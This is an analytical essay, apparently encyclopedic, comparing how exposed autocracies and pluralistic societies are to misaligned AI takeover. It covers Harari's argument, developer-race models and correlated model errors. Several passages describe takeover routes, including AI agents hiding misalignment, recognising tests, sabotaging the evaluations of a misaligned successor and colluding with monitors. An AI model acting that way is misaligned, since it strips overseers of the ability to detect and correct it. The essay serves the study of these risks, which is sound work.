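# Whether pluralistic societies are as exposed to misaligned AI takeover as autocracies

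## The claim that autocracies are more exposed to AI takeover, and the reply

In an AI takeover, AI systems suddenly or slowly gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes. None has happened, but researchers worry that one could, mainly because of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Most of the research is technical and is about how such goals might arise in training and how tests might reveal them. A smaller body of writing is about politics and whether some kinds of society are more exposed than others. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that dictatorships are more exposed. The reply is that open, competitive societies have other weaknesses, which may be just as serious.

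An autocracy is a state whose rulers face no effective check from elections, courts or a free press. A pluralistic society spreads power among independent institutions, firms and groups, and is usually a democracy with a market economy. Many countries fall between the two.

In a sudden takeover, an AI system, or many copies of one, escapes its developers' control and gathers money, computing power or weapons until people can no longer stop it. A slow takeover, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, has no clear date. People hand over more and more of the economy, the culture and the state because AI does the work better or more cheaply, until human wishes have little effect on what happens.

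Loss of control is a wider term that covers any situation, brief or lasting, in which people cannot direct or stop an AI system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) counts temporary episodes, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the term only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe active and passive forms. In the active form, an AI system works to get around human oversight. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions, because competitors do or because they trust the system, until oversight is no longer practical.

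A coup by people who use AI differs from a takeover by misaligned AI, because the AI in such a coup does what those people want. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies might seize power with AI systems loyal to them, even in established democracies.

### Harari's argument

The argument about dictators in Harari's *Nexus* (2024) grows out of the book's history of information networks. Its first premise, as Harari put it in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine Noema, is that a dictatorship is a centralized information network, in which everything has to flow to one hub, where one person decides. A democracy is a distributed network, in which companies, associations and private individuals make most decisions without asking the central government.

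Harari concludes that whoever controls the hub controls the state. His main example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who let one subordinate, Sejanus, control both his bodyguards and all his communications. Sejanus could have held him on the island of Capri indefinitely and told the Senate that he was ill. Harari counts dozens of Roman emperors whom generals, governors or relatives killed, overthrew or manipulated, and none who fell to a democratic revolution.

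An AI adviser would be another powerful subordinate, more capable than any general. Harari adds that autocrats tend to be extremely paranoid, and that courtiers have always known how to manipulate paranoid people.

A suspicious ruler might adopt AI for two reasons. First, it could make central control work where it failed before. Officials at the center of the Soviet economy could not process all the information that reached them, whereas an AI system improves with more data. Second, a ruler who distrusts his underlings can rely on AI instead. He then risks being controlled by it, but if he appoints people to supervise it, he creates a body that limits his own power. In a brief statement of the same argument, Harari says that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

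An AI trying to take power would face more obstacles in a democracy, Harari said in another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*. In the United States, lawmakers, judges, governors, journalists, big companies and nonprofit groups could all still oppose it, even if it had learned to manipulate the president. In an authoritarian state, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". Democracies also have what he calls self-correcting mechanisms, such as elections, courts and free media, which can undo a mistake made at the center. *Nexus* therefore concludes that dictators are probably the "weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*, he offers this as a warning, not a prediction.

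The Roman evidence is weaker than it first appears. It shows that emperors clearly fell to palace intrigue more often than to popular revolt, but it does not compare emperors with elected governments. The claim that autocracies are *more* exposed therefore rests almost entirely on the list of American institutions, and whether those institutions would act in time is a separate question.

Tiberius later regained power by secretly winning over Macro, who commanded Rome's fire brigade and night watch, at a time when Sejanus had lost touch with the details of the city's security. Macro overthrew Sejanus, and a few years later had Tiberius killed. Autocrats often keep rival security services to guard against this kind of capture, so a modern dictator's court may have more than one hub. A dictator's paranoia could also make him less exposed, because it might incline him to follow Harari's advice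 to rulers like Putin and Maduro not to rush to embrace AI.

The claim also assumes that an AI could manipulate the ruler. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, and rated the evidence on persuasion as "weakly plausible", with support only from narrow experiments. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones are probably more persuasive. The review also excludes passive loss of control, and Harari's scenario is largely passive because the ruler comes to depend on the machine.

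His claim is narrower than a claim about AI takeover in general. He told Spotmedia that a single computer deciding to kill all humans and take over the world is "extremely unlikely". He is describing the capture of a government from within by a system that its leaders chose to rely on.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about autocracies with a different argument. Authoritarian states keep order largely by coercion, which does not work on software, and many justify their rule by economic growth. If AI delivers that growth, the regime faces both a technology it cannot coerce and a growing number of unemployed, aggrieved citizens. The argument about growth seems specific to regimes without elections, but the argument about coercion is less so, because democracies cannot coerce software either.

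### The reply

Even if Harari is right that a dictator is easier to capture than a republic, a misaligned AI may not need a dictator. It could gain a position of power inside the company that built it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes how pluralistic societies could be exposed to AI takeover through handoff, the step-by-step transfer of work, review and decisions from people to AI agents. Models are getting better at hiding their misalignment and at recognizing when someone is testing them. If a company lets such agents run its AI research, they may help build a misaligned successor and sabotage the tests that would have exposed it. Believing the successor is safe, the company then uses it for the next round of research, and each misaligned model is more capable than the last. The models don't have to fool a ruler at any point. On this account, market competition drives the process,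 because a company that keeps people checking every step moves more slowly than a rival that does not.

An open economy adds to the risk because anyone with enough money and talent can start an AI project, and each project is another chance of failure. If one failure is enough to cause the harm, the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone. How fast the risk grows with the number of developers depends on how independent their failures are.

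Dispersed institutions may also fail differently from centralized ones but no less often. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) traces six AI systems used under different governments, from the United States to China. In both kinds of regime, it found people whose weak compliance made human oversight of these systems worthless. Centralized systems under security or military bodies often escaped formal oversight, while fragmented systems spread responsibility over so many parties that no one answered for the result. Six cases are too few to establish how often either problem occurs, and the study concerns repression by people, not misaligned AI. But a pluralistic society might lose track of an AI system in the second way, because no one in particular was responsible for watching it.

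Harari's list of obstacles looks even weaker if the institutions on it rely on the same AI models. Congressional staff, newsrooms, banks and charities can all buy their AI from the same few companies. A flaw in one widely used model would then simultaneously affect many of the bodies that Harari expects to resist. Harari's own concerns in *Nexus* lend some support to this objection. He asks what becomes of democracy once no human understands the financial system, and he fears that bots which befriend voters could sway elections. It is hard to seize a distributed network by persuading one person, but people can still lose control of it one part at a time.

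None of this shows that competition makes a takeover more likely on balance. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), researchers at Forethought, a research group, examined the related question of whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They accept that rivalry can push companies to neglect safety, but add that it can also push them to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference. Regulation could slow a race without ending competition. They conclude that a merger might raise or lower the risk of AI takeover, depending partly on how China responded. They tentatively oppose a merger because of a different danger, that it could concentrate power in human hands. *How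 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says of concentrated and widely spread AI that "neither pattern is automatically safe."

### Three meanings of "exposed"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "exposed", which can refer to:

- the chance that a takeover starts in a given society
- the chance that any one AI project in that society causes a takeover
- the chance that the society suffers a takeover, wherever it started

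A takeover may be more likely to start in a country with thirty fairly careful developers than in a country with one careless developer, even though each of the thirty projects is safer. Proof that private firms take more care than state laboratories would therefore show that the risk per project is lower, but not where a takeover is more likely to start. Similarly, the number of American AI companies is no evidence of how carefully any of them works.

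The word "starts" is also ambiguous. Harari is thinking of the first government that an AI captures, while the reply is mostly about the first developer that loses control of a model. The same takeover could include both events, in different countries and years apart.

The chance of suffering a takeover is largely the same everywhere. A model that escapes its developer can run on rented computers in any country, and an AI system that controlled one large state could use that state's army, money and diplomats against the rest. Harari compares an out-of-control AI to an out-of-control virus and to climate change, which can devastate countries with excellent environmental laws. He writes that everyone could be endangered if only a handful of societies fail to restrain AI. So if he is right that dictatorships are more exposed to takeover, democracies have as much reason to worry about that as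 the dictators do. Beijing likewise has as much reason as Americans do to worry about careless AI development in California.

Autocracies and pluralistic societies do not share the risk completely. An AI that captured a small, poor dictatorship might get no further. Gradual disempowerment would presumably move at different speeds under different laws, at least for a while. People within one country can also lose unequally. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how a government could use AI to tighten its control at the people's expense, but also notes that several parties can lose control at once.

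### Where companies build the strongest models

If a takeover requires the most capable AI of its day and begins with the developer, it would at present most likely begin in the United States, unless American developers are much more careful than those elsewhere. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, but these are some months behind. If Chinese developers took the lead, the same reasoning would make China the more likely starting point.

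Harari's scenario depends less on where the models come from. A ruler can install a system that somebody else trained, and even a dictatorship with no AI industry can use an open-weight model. A lag of some months offers little protection if an older model is already persuasive enough.

Developers within the leading countries differ a lot from one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists twelve that have published frameworks for managing severe risks. Nine are American, and the others are Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Google, xAI and Naver name misalignment or loss of control among the risks they cover. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Magic and G42 cover related abilities, such as automated AI research or autonomous operation. Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere list neither. The list includes no Chinese company because it covers only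 some of the signers of one set of international commitments, so it can't be used to compare political systems. It does show that voluntary caution is uneven among firms that mostly work in democracies. Outsiders have so far done little to check whether the firms follow their frameworks.

### What the comparison turns on

How the two kinds of society compare depends on four quantities. The first is the chance that each developer fails, meaning that it builds or deploys a misaligned AI that escapes its control. The second is the number of developers. The third is how far their failures are shared. Ten companies that copy each other's training methods may all have the same hidden flaw. They then offer fewer than ten separate chances of failure, but a single flaw can make several systems fail together. The fourth is containment, the chance that people or other AI systems stop a failed AI before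 it gains lasting power.

Harari's argument is nearly all about containment. He holds that a republic gives people many places to stop an AI and a dictatorship gives them very few. The reply is mostly about how many developers there are and how often they fail. Its only point about containment is that legislatures, courts and newsrooms may not stay independent of the AI systems they use. Each side could be right about its main point, since a pluralistic society might produce more failures and also stop more of them.

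## Single points of failure and weakest links

A single point of failure is a part whose failure brings down the whole system. A weakest-link system has many such parts, like a chain that breaks if any link does. Harari's dictator is a single point of failure, while a country with many AI developers looks more like a weakest-link system, if one developer's mistake is enough to cause a takeover.

### The smallest, the total and the largest effort

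A public good, such as a flood defense, benefits everyone whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer added weakest-link goods, where the smallest contribution sets the amount that everyone gets, and best-shot goods, where the largest contribution does.

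Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three cases with a city's walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the builders' combined work, the sum matters. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over its lowest point, the minimum matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest one counts, the maximum matters.

In Varian's model, person *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ* and has an expected payoff of *P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ*. *F* is the sum, minimum or maximum of everyone's efforts, *P(F)* is the probability that the system works, *vᵢ* is the value of success to that person, and *cᵢ* is their cost per unit of effort. When *F* is the sum, the person with the most to gain relative to cost makes all the effort and the others free ride. When *F* is the minimum, the weakest-link case, nobody benefits from working harder than the least motivated person,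 who therefore sets the level for everyone.

When some people find the work harder than others do, adding people makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort, because a newcomer may find the work easier than anyone before. If reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort, adding people makes the system less reliable, because a newcomer may find the work harder. When everyone is identical, adding people changes neither system's reliability. So in this model, extra developers do harm only if some of them are less careful than the rest.

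People may also behave better in weakest-link situations than this suggests. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. However, Varian's model leaves out the prize for finishing first that AI companies compete for.

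*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies all three rules to different parts of AI safety. Common standards for assessing safety need contributions from many countries, since developers could otherwise move to places with lighter regulation. Preventing unsafe development is a weakest-link problem because, like an outbreak of disease, unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. A breakthrough in safety research is a best-shot good, because once one group has found it, everyone can use it.

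Having many developers is a disadvantage for preventing the first failure, which is mostly a weakest-link problem because it depends on the least careful developer. It may be an advantage for discovering how to build safe AI, which is closer to a best-shot problem because it depends on the most successful one. Containment seems to be a mixture. Defensive work by many organizations adds up, and one alert observer may be enough to raise the alarm, but one careless data center may also be enough to host an escaped model.

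### The chance that at least one developer fails

Suppose that *n* developers each have a probability *p* of failing during some period, and that their failures are independent. Each one avoids failure with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one fails is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A failure leads to a takeover only if nobody contains it. If *c* is the probability of containment, the takeover risk is:

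[1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ] × (1 − *c*)

Nobody knows the real values of *p* and *c*, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6%. The takeover risk is then 0.48% if containment works 95% of the time, and 1.9% if it works 80% of the time. A single project with the same 1% chance of failure, and nobody outside it able to contain the result, has a takeover risk of 1%. Ten developers are therefore safer than one only if containment works more than about 90% of the time.

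The flipping point rises with the number of developers:

| Developers, each with a 1% chance of failure | Chance that at least one fails | Containment needed to match one uncontained project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 66% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 90% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% |

When each developer has a small probability *p* of failure, a society with *n* developers has to stop all but about one in *n* failures to be as safe as a society with a single project that nobody can contain.

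This comparison favors pluralism too much, because even a secretive state project has some outsiders who might stop a failed AI, such as rival agencies or other governments. If these outsiders contained half of the project's failures, its takeover risk would be 0.5%, and ten independent developers would need about 95% containment to match that.

The example also gives every developer the same chance of failure, which hides the weakest link. Suppose instead that nine careful developers have a 0.1% chance each and a careless one has 5%. The chance of at least one failure is about 5.9%, nearly all of it from the careless developer. Halving the risk at all nine careful developers would lower the total only to 5.4%, while halving it at the careless one would lower the total to 3.4%. A government with limited staff should probably focus mostly on the worst developer, if it can tell which one that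 is.

The risk also depends on what *n* counts. A single project that trains ten models, one after another, may create about as many risks of failure as ten companies that train one each. And because an escaped model can cross borders, *n* should usually include developers worldwide. If a country merged its ten developers into one while two others operated abroad, the chance of a failure somewhere would fall from 11% to 3%, not to 1%.

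This simple formula leaves a lot out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the first failure, its spread, people's failure to intervene and the loss of any chance of recovery as separate steps, and argues that evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It also warns against using the same multiplication for every route to catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment, in particular, may have no moment of failure to count. The formula is more useful for sudden takeovers, where it shows how good a pluralistic society's containment would need to be.

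### Flaws that developers share

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a shared flaw makes several developers fail together. Suppose that half of each developer's 1% risk comes from one flaw that all ten share, and that this flaw also disables containment, perhaps because the AI systems meant to catch a misaligned model have the same flaw. The shared flaw then has a 0.5% chance of causing a takeover. The other half of each developer's risk is independent, so the chance of at least one such failure is 4.9%, and containment that stops 95% of these failures leaves about a 0.24% chance of takeover. The total takeover risk is about 0.74%, up from 0.48%.

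Better containment cannot reduce this risk below 0.5%, because the shared flaw gets past it every time. Most of the damage comes from the loss of containment, not from the sharing itself. If the flaw left containment at 95%, the total risk would be only about 0.27%, lower than with independent failures, because ten developers who fail together give an AI fewer separate occasions to escape. (Ten failures at once might be harder to contain than one, which this figure ignores.)

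Even a shared flaw that disables containment can lower the overall risk if containment was already poor. With 80% containment of the other failures, the risk is 1.5%, compared with 1.9% if all failures were independent. If the ten developers shared every flaw, their combined risk would be 1%, the same as for a single uncontained project. Shared flaws therefore bring a pluralistic society's risk closer to that of a centralized one, which raises the risk if the society is good at containment and lowers it if the society is bad at it.

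### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled the general concern about shared flaws mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker, but they all then make the same errors, which can leave the group worse off than if its members had relied on their own noisier judgments. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. This result is less reassuring about takeover, where the concern is one very bad outcome rather than the average quality of many decisions.

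Language models from different companies seem to make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have led them to agree a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, with more answer choices per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

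Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Models from different developers may therefore become less diverse as they improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged independently, 0.75²⁰ of the applicants, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Five or six independent firms would leave out roughly the same share. If the bodies that Harari relies on to resist an AI used language models in a similar way, the AI might face far fewer independent obstacles than there are institutions.

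In another test, Kim and colleagues had models grade the answers of other models. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. Companies that rely on one AI system to check another for containment may therefore miss errors that both make.

Different AI models also make similar forecasting errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Under a standard formula, *n* forecasters whose errors have correlation *r* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones.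 With *r* = 0.77, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Copies of the same model add little independent judgment. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model traded in a simulated market and were worth about as much as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone.

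Spiro suggests that models resemble each other because companies give them similar designs and train them on similar human feedback and much of the same internet text. The models he studied are now old, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy suggests that newer ones could be even more alike. He found no clear evidence that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, though his test was too small to rule this out.

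A serious objection to these measurements is that errors can coincide because some questions are hard, just as two students who never met will both miss the hardest questions on an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. The objection carries some weight because Raghavan co-wrote the original paper on monoculture and Nikhil Garg co-wrote the 2025 study.

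But the correction can also hide real monoculture. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the questions they all miss will look difficult. Jo and colleagues found little excess correlation when they looked only at OpenAI's models, and more as they added other companies' models. In one of their two datasets, they could not determine whether there was real monoculture. In the other, which had many more open-weight models, they concluded that there was some, because the models clustered by developer and not by subject.

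Ten developers who all fail because alignment is very hard are no better protected against takeover than ten who all fail because they copied the same faulty method. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because more varied methods would help with a copied fault but perhaps not with a problem that is hard for everyone.

None of these studies measured misalignment. A wrong answer on an exam doesn't imply a dangerous goal, and models' goals might be more or less alike than their exam errors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) comes closer by examining which conditions would make each safety technique fail. Many techniques rely on feedback from humans or AI systems, so they could all fail if judging work turned out to be hardly easier than producing it. Several techniques could also fail at once if capabilities jumped suddenly, or if AI systems colluded with the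 systems they were supposed to monitor. Companies that combine several techniques may therefore have less protection than the number of techniques suggests.

Flaws could also pass directly from one model to another through training data. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied an effect that other researchers had reported in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, it sometimes came to prefer the same animal. Filtering out mentions of the animal would not prevent this, because the training data contains none.

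The effect was fragile. It appeared when Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model, but disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions given before each question. In one case, a student model named the wolf as its favorite animal 50% of the time when those instructions matched the ones from training, but only 13% of the time without them, compared with 9% before training. These were small open-weight models with harmless preferences, a very different case from a hidden goal passing between rival companies' best systems. The results on shared errors are much better evidence for common-cause failure.

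### The unilateralist's curse

The arithmetic so far treats failure as a matter of chance, but a developer can also cause harm through a deliberate decision that turns out to be wrong, such as releasing a model it believes is safe. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the problem that arises when several well-meaning actors can each take such a step alone. Each actor estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. The step happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic actor, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

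Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the step is harmful by one standard deviation of the error. A lone actor will wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. If five actors judge independently, they will all hold back only 42% of the time (0.84⁵), so at least one will go ahead 58% of the time. With ten actors, the figure is 82%. An open-weight release makes this worse because everyone who downloads the model becomes another actor.

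But if the same five actors decided by majority vote, and all kept to the result, they would go ahead only about 3% of the time. A lone ruler would go ahead 16% of the time, which is between the two. So a pluralistic society can be much more reckless or much more careful than a dictator, depending on whether its members can act alone or need each other's consent. AI companies that each decide for themselves when to release a model are like the five who act alone. A licensing board with several independent members, whose decisions bind every company, would be closer to the majority vote.

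If all five actors followed the same AI model's advice, they would be right or wrong together, and the 58% and the 3% would both become 16%. A board whose members all relied on one model would be as likely to err as a single official who used it.

### More draws from the urn, or more chances of a solution

The same disagreement came up in the comments on Forethought's essay about merging Western AI projects. One reader compared AI development to drawing balls from an urn, where some balls are aligned AI systems and others are misaligned. Each additional project is another draw. The reader argued that a bad draw does more harm than a good one can undo, because attacking is easier than defending. People die easily, extorting a few of them might be enough to gain control, and technologies such as engineered pandemics seem to favor the attacker. An aligned system that arrives three months before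 a misaligned one would therefore give little protection. The reader wanted to make as few draws as possible, inspect each ball carefully, and use any aligned systems to improve the odds before the next draw.

In terms of the formula, the reader believes that *c* is low. Without containment, ten developers with a 1% risk each are nearly ten times as dangerous as one. The reader applied the same reasoning to theft. If hackers had a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project, but only a 33% chance against each of three less tempting ones, they would still have a 70% chance of stealing at least one model from the three. The reader made these numbers up, and the 70% figure depends on the three attempts being independent.

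One of the essay's authors replied that a single responsible laboratory could change the situation for everyone. It could find and share a solution to alignment, publish strong experimental evidence that standard training methods produce AI systems that seek power, or leave its competitors without an excuse by showing that safe methods can also be profitable. This is Hirshleifer's best-shot case, which uses the same formula as before. If each of ten laboratories had a 10% chance of finding a solution, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would find it. The advantage of having several laboratories would be smaller if they all tried the same ideas, or if one large laboratory with all of their staff and computers had a much better chance than 10%.

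The reader doubted that companies would give competitors something as valuable as an alignment solution, and had seen no sign of companies competing to be the safest. The reader also estimated the chance that each development would meaningfully change the risk if it happened, giving only 75% for a shared solution, 30% for evidence of power-seeking and 20% for better practices. The author answered that compelling evidence would change how staff, managers and regulators behave at every project, and preferred five projects of which two had solved alignment to one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. With five projects, three would still lack a solution, so the preference makes sense only if they receive one in time or the two successful projects can use their own AI systems to defend against them.

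The dispute was partly about the meaning of "centralized". The author called development centralized only if a single project trains the most advanced models. The reader also counted strict rules about who may train which models, because one body would then decide. Several companies under a common licensing system would therefore be decentralized by the author's definition and centralized by the reader's, though both might accept that arrangement.

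Their views also moved somewhat closer together. The author had said from the start that the balance could easily reverse once AI is powerful enough to design world-ending weapons. Later, the reader pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers had kept using them. The author agreed that this was some evidence against relying on customers to reward safety. The author still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but now added that two were probably better than six. This is reasonable if containment is moderately good. If each project has a 1% chance of failure, people would have to contain about half of all failures to make two projects as safe as a single uncontained one, and 83% to make six as safe.

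## How the number of rival developers affects caution

In the weakest-link calculation, each developer had a fixed chance of failure, however many rivals it had. But rivals may make a developer less careful, because a company that spends months testing a model gives its competitors months to get ahead. If caution falls as the number of developers rises, a pluralistic society is more exposed both because it has more developers and because each of them is more likely to fail.

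### A race in which safety costs speed

The much-cited *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

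A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a number *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team would gain by being the only one to change its level. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's.

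Take two teams that know nothing and choose the same *s*, so that each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of the rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the gain is *εes*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/2, because in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. Gain and cost balance at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). With *n* teams, each wins only 1/*n* of the time, and the balance moves to:

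*s* = *μ* / (*en*), or 1 if that is smaller

More rivals make each team less careful because a team that will probably lose the race anyway risks less by making its own AI dangerous.

If two teams each know only their own capability, each chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the largest risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

If both teams' capabilities are public, their caution depends on the size of the lead, *Δ*. The leader can be safer than the second team by up to *Δ* and still win, so *s*₁ = *s*₂ + *Δ*. The second team gets (1 − *e*)*s*₁ by letting the leader win and *s*₂ by just overtaking it, so it stops cutting corners when *s*₂ = (1 − *e*)*s*₁. Together these give *s*₁ = *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, so a close race is dangerous even between two very capable teams.

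With *μ* = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk in every row, and less enmity always means less risk. Extra teams can lower the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. But at an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when *μ* is above about 3.8, where the risk with two teams is already down to 5%.

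The danger is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own, but it does not always grow as teams learn more about each other, as the paper's abstract says it does. When skill matters little, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge at any enmity below 1. The order reverses when skill matters more and enmity is high. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2, the risk is 33% if capabilities are private and 42% if they are public.

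In all but one of the table's cases, the first rival adds more risk than the next three combined. A team with no rivals has no reason to cut corners, so in the model it chooses complete safety and causes no disasters. This result depends on the assumption that any team willing to go slowly can build a safe AI. The model leaves out failures caused by incompetence or by staff being afraid to tell their boss about a problem, which are among the main worries about a single state-run project. It therefore isolates the effect of competition, and a real monopolist would be less safe than it implies.

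### Assumptions that change the answer

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They add a "decisiveness" parameter *m*, which sets how much a small lead improves the odds. At *m* = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Lower decisiveness usually makes the race safer, because a team gains less from cutting corners. Decisiveness also changes the result about information. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above about 6.

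When rivals' positions are public, those who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close cut more corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm secrecy can do with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build missiles. In 1961, when the United States had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

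They also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. Dropping it seems right for AI, since a model that comes second can also escape. Each team then receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 1 and no team knows its own capability, each team chooses half as much safety as before.

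Teams in the models above choose their safety level once, but real companies can watch each other and respond. Including this in a model can give a more hopeful result. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. Further progress brings higher profits but also a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. At some point the risk is so high that a firm would stop even if its rival's technology advanced no further. If one firm stops there, the other sees it and stops too. Each firm can work this out in advance, so neither goes past that point.

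This result depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops and trusting the other to be rational. If news of a stop arrives slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. If each thinks the other is likely never to stop, both always race until disaster strikes. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for a stopping point extends to more than two firms, but the necessary trust seems harder to achieve with more firms. If each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of stopping, there is only a 59% chance that all five would stop.

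The models also differ on what firms need to know about their rivals. Knowing how capable a close rival is can make a team more reckless, while knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safe to stop as well. A government that wants to slow a race would therefore do better to verify what companies are doing than to publish who is ahead.

The economist Gan (2026) models a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He assumes that three labs competing at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. He takes both figures from a scenario rather than deriving them from his model. Under these assumptions, the risk would be 53% with two labs and 81% with four or five. If a common rule set the pace for all three labs, the risk would fall to 6%.

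The 6% risk depends on an extreme rule, under which labs would devote 0.06% of their computing power to making models more capable and take 69 months. If a rule could delay progress by at most a year, the risk would be 47%. The effect of adding labs also depends on how Gan counts the hazard. In his main version, adding a lab divides the same total hazard among more labs, so each has less reason to worry about its share. If each new lab brings its own hazard instead, individual labs may become more careful as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculates, up to five labs.

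### What AI companies did in 2026

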